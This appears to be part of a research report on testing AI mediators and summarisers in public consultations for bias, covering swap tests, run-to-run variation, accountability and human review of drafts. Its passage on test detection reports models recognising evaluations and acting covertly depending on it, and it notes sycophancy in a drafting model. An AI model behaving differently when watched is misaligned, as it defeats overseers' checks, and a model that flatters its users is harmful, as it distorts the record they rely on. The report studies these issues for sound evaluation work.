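The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how much the gap varies from pair to pair:

pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes (2.8 × 10 / 2)² = 14² = 196 pairs.

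A live group can't hold the same discussion twice. Researchers would have to assign some groups to one mediator and others to another, so the comparison would include the random variation of both sets. If groups' results also have a standard deviation of 10 points, this doubles the number to 392 groups per condition:

| Gap to detect | Paired runs of a model | Live groups per condition |
|---|---|---|
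| 5 points | 32 | 63 |
| 2 points | 196 | 392 |
| 1 point | 784 | 1,568 |

With five people in each group, the 2-point test would need 3,920 participants. A model could produce its 392 summaries in a few hours.

The 196 pairs should come from different sets of comments. If the tester used 49 sets four times each, and half of the variation in the gap came from the comments, the 196 pairs would provide only as much information as 78 independent ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, dealt with this problem in a swap test of hiring. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Each job supplied four pairs, so they treated those four as a cluster when calculating the uncertainty.

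Their test copied a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The firms favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the test, favoured them by 2.1 points. Few comparisons of human and AI bias are this direct, although the models received short profiles and output only "yes" or "no".

Rerunning a model tests the text it produces, but not how that text affects people. In the charity experiment, an accurate and even-handed list of proposals may still have anchored the group. A tester could replay a recorded discussion with the participants' views swapped and compare the model's next message, but wouldn't learn how the real group would have replied. Swap tests are therefore better suited to models that condense or draft text than to models that facilitate discussions, which still need trials with live groups.

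### Why comparing outcomes can't expose a uniform bias

A lottery like the one in São Tomé shows how leaders differ, but any bias they share cancels out of the comparison. If every group uses the same model, there are no differences between mediators to compare. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. If 200 school districts use the same model and all adopt permissive rules for an AI tutor, the cause may be the parents' views or the model's bias.

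A swap test solves the problem because the tester knows exactly what changed. It can also expose a bias that people share, as the invented CVs did with employers. To test people who summarise comments, an organiser could give half of them the original comments and the other half the mirrored ones. Each person should see only one version, since anyone who had read both would probably recognise the test. If 125 people each wrote one summary, and the summaries' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. Testing a model is therefore better mainly because it costs less and can detect smaller gaps.

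Testing finds only the biases that someone thought to look for. If nobody has tested whether arguments that mention religion get dropped, one of 20 people condensing the comments might still keep such an argument and ask why the others left it out. Copies of one model are unlikely to differ in this way, so an organiser could have a few people or a different model condense a sample of the same comments.

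### Does the same model give the same answer twice?

A model often gives different answers to identical requests, even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which it always chooses the most likely next word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at this setting, and a small Llama model did so in about 9%.

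Sometimes the conclusions differ too. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, ten times for each combination of model, prompting method and temperature. Most runs, like the human analyst, found no significant relationship between how many appointments a department made and how often it reappointed people. But the estimates varied in size and sign, and a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. Many of the differences came from choices the instructions left open, such as how to handle missing values.

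People vary in the same way. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 teams used the same data to check whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a task closer to condensing a consultation. Eleven models each read 19 instruction files three times and listed the rules and other components they contained. The average overlap between two lists by the same model for the same file was 0.22, where 1 means identical lists, and reconciling differences in naming raised it only to 0.25. Synonyms still counted as disagreements, so the real overlap was probably higher. Even so, a model asked twice for the themes of a consultation might well give two different lists.

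Cui and Alexander recommend repeating an analysis and considering the whole spread of results. An organiser could repeat the analysis of themes and ask officials to look at any that appear in only some runs.

Repeating a test also requires the model to remain available. In an earlier part of the study, Sarkar measured eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can now rerun that part as designed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that companies may change a commercial model without notice, and advises researchers to archive its raw outputs. If a participant objects to a summary a year later, those outputs may be all that is left to examine. Human teams also break up, but a former member can still answer questions.

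### What an organiser has to publish

Outsiders can run a swap test only if they know how the mediator works. In an unusually helpful public record of Consult, the British tool for sorting comments, DSIT describes each step, names the model and says that the code is open. The code includes the prompts, so a critic could put mirrored comments through the same steps.

But the record doesn't identify the exact model. The only version it gives, from February 2024, is the version of the interface Consult used to access GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out three months later, and OpenAI has released several versions of it. The record also lists the opacity of commercial models as a risk.

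Officials can edit Consult's output, so an auditor would also need a log of their edits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such a log shows exactly where people overrode a program.

Incomplete logs can make a result impossible to interpret. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of models debated which of two answers was better. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a model's first verdict, and it didn't save the original replies, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was real.

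Public tests can help outsiders detect bias even when the model is closed. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness so that other developers could rerun it, which also lets rivals check whether it favours Anthropic's own models. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 95% for two Claude models, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Llama 4. However, the test covers chatbots' answers on political topics, so a high score doesn't show that a model summarises comments fairly.

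### Can a model pass the test and still be biased?

A bias test's result may apply only to the wording the tester used. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes. When they put a question in three equivalent wordings, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% when they repeated identical wording three times. With 200 answers per model, tests that used one wording throughout missed the model's overall bias score by 10.6 points on average. Spreading the same number of answers across many wordings and tasks cut the error to 1.9 points.

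A swap test with 196 pairs and one prompt can therefore give a precise but narrow result. That may be enough for an organiser who will use exactly that prompt, but it can't support a general claim that the model is fair.

Simple tests can also miss biases that appear in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that leading models showed little racial or gender bias when they screened CVs under instructions to avoid it. The researchers then added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under the same instructions against bias, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also argues for testing models on realistic, open-ended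 requests. For a condenser, this would mean testing it with real comments, at their real length and number, and the background papers it will receive.

Another risk is that a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that leading models can often tell a test from real use. Evidence on whether this changes their behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, including the thought that it might be in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

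A swapped set of comments looks much like an ordinary one, so this problem may be smaller for condensers. Mixing test sets into the model's normal work would reduce it further. Tests of people need similar precautions, because employers who had known the CVs were invented might have treated them more fairly.

Asking a model to explain itself is a weak check for bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions. Gan and colleagues found that a model's required answer conflicted with its written explanation in 34% of cases, though some of the required answers didn't necessarily mean that the model agreed with a stereotype. Consult gives a reason for each theme it assigns. That reason can help an official spot a misreading, but it may not be why the model chose the theme.

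### What people make possible

Human explanations are unreliable too, but a person can add facts that are missing from the transcript. A facilitator might explain that a proposal disappeared from the record because its author withdrew it during a break. A model asked about this later has no memory of the discussion, so it can only construct an explanation from the text it receives.

Minutes and recordings let a critic count how often a facilitator interrupted each participant and check whose suggestions reached the final list. The same method works equally well for models, whose messages are already in writing.

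Declarations of interest help testers decide where to look for bias. If a drafter used to work for a political consultancy, the organiser can have someone else check the drafter's wording on campaign essays. A model has no work history to declare, although its developer may have a stake in the rule.

Double coding, in which two people sort the same comments separately, shows which comments need a third reader, but it misses any bias the two share. The organiser can measure noise in one person's work by slipping some of the same comments into a later batch.

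### Correcting one mediator or all of them

Mullainathan contrasts updating software with changing people's attitudes, and notes that training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. That comparison is a little unfair to people, because an organisation can also change the procedure they follow. In one of the Yale votes, a rule about taking turns raised support for the less popular option without changing any moderator's opinion. But an organiser has to teach a new rule to every facilitator and check that they follow it, whereas they can change the prompt for every use of a model at once.

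Rewriting the prompt may not correct a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against bias, and none was reliable under realistic conditions. They had more success editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, which kept the bias below 2.5% in every case. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers of closed models don't have. An organiser can more easily change the procedure, as Cunningham and colleagues did to keep speeches in the middle of a debate from being neglected.

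Corrections can also overshoot. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, seven of the 13 newer models clearly favoured black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and none significantly favoured white-sounding ones. OpenAI's models went from a 2.1-point preference for white-sounding names in 2023 to a 0.6-point preference for black-sounding ones in 2024, and to no significant gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect changes in the later stages of training caused the reversal. An organiser who tested the 2023 model and then upgraded to the 2024 one would have been checking for a bias in the opposite direction to the one it had.

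Tessler and colleagues therefore have good reason to recommend continued monitoring of AI mediators. Suppose a consultation service rewrites its prompt to protect minority arguments, and the new wording leads the model to invent such arguments. Every consultation that uses the prompt will then contain invented arguments. The service could catch many such mistakes by running its saved swap tests on each new prompt before releasing it.

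The organiser could then introduce the new prompt in a randomly chosen half of its discussions. By comparing the two halves, it could measure how the new prompt changed live groups' decisions, which isn't possible when every group has the same mediator.

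## Who answers for a biased mediator, and does human review help?

An organiser can run a swap test at any time, but a participant who thinks the record misstates her view has to persuade someone else to act. Her chances of succeeding depend on who handled her words and who is responsible for the result.

### What can a participant do about it?

Suppose Chloe, who wants the model to refuse campaign essays, reads that her group "broadly supported" writing them.

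| Chloe wants to | Facilitator | Official who condensed or drafted | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object at once | She can speak up in front of the group | She can't, because she isn't there | She can if the organiser built in a way to reply |
| Hear the reasons | The facilitator can answer from memory | The official can answer if the question gets through | It can generate reasons, which may not be the real ones |
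| Appeal | To the organiser | To the department, and sometimes to a court | To the body that used the model |
| Have the work redone | By someone else, at another session | By a colleague, slowly | By another model, cheaply |

Speaking up is hardest when the facilitator has power over the speaker, as in Porto Alegre, where moderators warned that critics' projects would get no money. Software can make objecting routine. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people about workplace policies and predicted how strongly each would support a proposal. Participants saw their own predicted position and the interview excerpts that others would see, and could click "Disagree with prediction?" to correct the prediction. A consultation tool could likewise send people the themes it had assigned to their comments.

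A model may also give in too easily. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a report with Google's Gemini, and 62% of them noticed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. If a mediator behaved like that, the person who complained most persistently could get it to rewrite the record.

Courts offer a slower route. In *George Martin & Ors v The Chancellor of the Exchequer*, the claimants argued that the British government had promised to consult on changes to tax reliefs and then consulted too narrowly. The government defended the consultation, but also argued that the courts shouldn't decide the matter, that the claim came too late and that one claimant had no standing to bring it. Chloe could face similar objections before a judge looked at her comment.

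Using a model may not make this easier. Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) calls the existing legal safeguards on AI fragmented and warns that judicial review lacks "bite" in practice. MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use* (2026) reports that two campaigners planned to challenge a consultation on children's online safety in which AI would process the responses. They objected that parents and children had to let companies including Meta and Google receive their data, which would be a concern however accurately the model sorted the responses.

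The model's main advantage is that someone can redo its work. Consult's developers told the innovation charity Nesta that one recent analysis cost less than £240 in model fees. At that price, a department could repeat a disputed analysis with another company's model, although two models that share a bias might make the same mistake.

### Who is responsible when a model did the work?

DSIT's public record for Consult lists the department that owns the tool and the team that built it. The team's director is the senior responsible owner. But other departments use the tool for their own consultations, OpenAI supplied the model, and officials edit the themes. If an objection disappears, the cause could be OpenAI's training, the team's prompt or an official who merged two themes.

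Participants can't be expected to work out the source of a bias, so the body that ran the consultation should answer to them. It chose the tool, holds the comments and can correct the report, and it can then take the matter up with its suppliers. The developer can reasonably be held responsible for faults it could have found in advance, such as a political tilt that appears in every customer's summaries. The official who signed the report can answer for the checks one person could realistically make, which don't include reading 50,000 comments.

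Disclosure rules may not cover every AI mediator. The UK government requires central government bodies to publish records for algorithmic tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people. A tool that summarizes comments on a policy arguably does neither, though Consult has a published record anyway.

When an AI company consults the public about its own model, it may be both the organiser and the developer, and may also employ whoever signs the result. An unhappy participant can appeal only to the company that made the decision, and judicial review generally applies to public bodies.

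### How does the public see AI mediators?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions and checking facts. In three of the six, chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three human moderators did. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

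On a seven-point scale, interest was 0.30 points lower with AI, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. The share of people whose interest was above the midpoint fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

People were wary of AI for summarising comments, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, which are the jobs that researchers consider most promising for it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no such reluctance about fact-checking. Among the 761 people who had little or no interest in at least one AI-run discussion, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred people. (A language model sorted these answers into categories.)

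The penalty also grew with people's existing concern about AI's risks. Each additional point of concern on a seven-point scale lowered interest in the AI version by a further 0.13 points. The penalty nearly disappears for someone two points less worried than average and almost doubles for someone two points more worried.

These people never used an AI mediator, whereas participants in DeepMind's experiment read a machine's statements and preferred them. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that experiments often pay or require people to take part, while real consultations are voluntary. People have to decide whether to join before they see how well the mediator works.

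Opinion was more favourable in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). Nesta put 144 people, broadly reflective of the British public, in 18 groups. They spent three and a half hours watching videos about Consult, discussing it and answering questions. Afterwards, 67% agreed that it would benefit consultations and 10% disagreed, while 45% agreed that its benefits outweighed its risks and 29% disagreed. When participants could choose up to three of six safeguards, 85% chose human oversight. More than half wanted clear records and guidelines, provided that someone enforced them.

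This support may rest partly on a claim that the evaluations of Consult never tested. Participants were told that Consult reduces human bias because analysts' expectations don't influence the themes it finds. The developer also reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance.

Nesta recommends telling the public when AI is in use, although several groups feared this would put people off. The German result suggests those groups were right, at least about people who learn nothing else about the tool.

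### Why acceptance and bias are separate questions

People can accept a decision process even when its outcome goes against them. Fulay and colleagues tested their system on 181 people. They randomly assigned who did the AI interview and who explored a display of other participants' positions and recorded experiences. Every participant then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display rated the process as more legitimate and trusted it more than those who had not.

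That helps an organiser whose process is fair, but an organiser with a biased drafter could gain trust in the same way, just as participants in the charity experiment liked facilitators that may have steered their money. Distrust isn't good evidence of bias either, since the German respondents hadn't seen any output to judge.

Acceptance does matter for bias because it affects who takes part. Suppose half of the people a company invites are sceptical of AI and want its model to refuse to write campaign essays, while the rest want it to write them. With a human facilitator, 47% of each half attend. With an AI facilitator, 33% of the sceptics and 47% of the others attend, so overall attendance falls to 40%, as in the German survey. Sceptics then make up only 41% of the group, and support for writing the essays rises from 50% to 59% before the discussion starts. This is an extreme case because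 it assigns the whole drop to the sceptics. But attitudes to AI are most likely to match opinions on the question when the consultation is itself about AI.

### What happens to people who write with a biased model

The usual compromise is to let a model write the draft and have a person check it. This works only if the draft doesn't change the checker's judgment.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which hidden instructions had steered towards one side. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

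Their own opinions seemed to shift too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, but the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted about half as far as those of the fastest writers.

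The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, so an ordinary model would probably have less influence. Even so, people rarely noticed the slant, and only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant saw that its suggestions were unbalanced.

A later experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues covered several political issues, including the death penalty. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the model's position even among people who used none of its text. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Telling people that the AI was biased, either beforehand or afterwards, didn't help. A reviewer who rejects a model's wording may still move towards the position it expresses.

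### Do people correct a model's draft?

The models in those experiments had instructions to take sides. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied models without such instructions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, based on the person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.

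Writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Warning writers about these distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

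This is discouraging for human review because writers know their own opinions best, and an official checking a summary of other people's opinions has much less to go on. A second model might not help as a reviewer either, since all three models tended to distort the writers' opinions in the same direction.

The writers had little at stake, however, and experts can be more demanding. In the climate study, Gemini drafted a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents, and the scientists more than doubled its length. They removed a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening, lowered the stated confidence in a human cause from medium to low, and added contrary evidence missing from the draft. Buck and colleagues observe that the model seemed to play down disagreements. Critics made the same complaint about Canada's consultation summary.

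The scientists kept 94% of the draft's sentences, but the study counted a sentence as kept if the final report covered the same idea, even in very different words. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) counted matching text instead, and found that a professional who filled in a form from a system's draft kept 7.9% of its answers. Because the measures differ, the two percentages don't show which reviewers were stricter. The climate study also had no group working without a draft, so we don't know what the scientists would have written from scratch. When asked, 31% of the scientists agreed that the draft had anchored them, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

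These experts could correct the drafts because they knew things the model had missed or couldn't supply, such as recent research or the right price. Someone reviewing a consultation summary has that kind of knowledge only after reading the comments. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them, but on major consultations they won't check every response. Computer Weekly reports that the Department for Transport puts most of its effort into checking the list of themes.

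People are starting to use the same arrangement to write rules for AI. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes experts who drafted rules for a language model using a system that suggested wording. One pair started slowly and sped up once the suggestions gave them more ideas. Those ideas may have been good, but a reader can't tell from the final rules which ones the pair would have had alone.

### Three ways to combine people and models

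Editing is only one way to use both a person and a model:

| Arrangement | Bias it can catch | Bias it can miss | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits the model's draft | Errors the editor can recognise | Missing arguments, and slants that read well | Yes, but mostly outside consultations |
| A person and a model draft separately, and someone examines the differences | Anything that only one of them left out or tilted | Biases they share | Only in part |
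| Participants vote on rival drafts | Anything most participants notice and dislike | Unfairness to a minority | Yes, in small groups |

Editing can hide how far an editor's own view is from the model's draft. In the example from the start of the report, the model's typical rule was at 55 and the typical human drafter's was at 63. If an editor whose own view is at 63 moves the model's draft a fifth of the way towards it, the rule ends up at 56.6 and the record shows a correction of only 1.6 points. A separate draft by the same editor would reveal the full 8-point gap, which is a good reason to go back to the comments.

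Having people do the analysis separately also exposes what the tool omits. The Department for Transport's tool missed a quarter of the themes that people had found. An official editing the tool's list would have had to think of the missing themes unprompted, but one with a separate list would have seen them at once.

The closest tests so far, including the comparison of Consult with two teams of water experts, measured how often people and the tool agreed, but didn't report whether examining the disagreements led to a fairer result. OpenAI compared a researcher's proposals with a model's, but didn't measure which proposals served the participants better.

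Having officials repeat all of the tool's work would cancel much of the saving from using it, but checking a sample may be enough. Officials who read 200 randomly chosen comments without seeing the tool's answers would probably find an argument that only 1% of commenters make. In a similar example from Nesta's description of human oversight, an analyst assigns themes to a sample of responses and compares them with the tool's.

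The person who wrote the human draft shouldn't settle the differences alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 33% of the time. Naaman told Science News Explores that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. This at least leaves a record that a third person could compare with the model's version.

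Letting participants vote between human and machine statements, as DeepMind did, avoids dependence on a single reviewer, but voters can favor the wrong qualities. Röttger and colleagues built a version of their writing assistant that generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own stance. This version cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59% to 49%, probably because it also made them sound less clear and confident.

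An organiser could reduce this problem by asking participants which draft they like and which leaves out something they said. The organiser should count the answers separately for each side of the dispute. If Chloe's side reports an omission in one draft far more often than the other side does, the organiser has a reason to reopen that draft, even if it won the vote.
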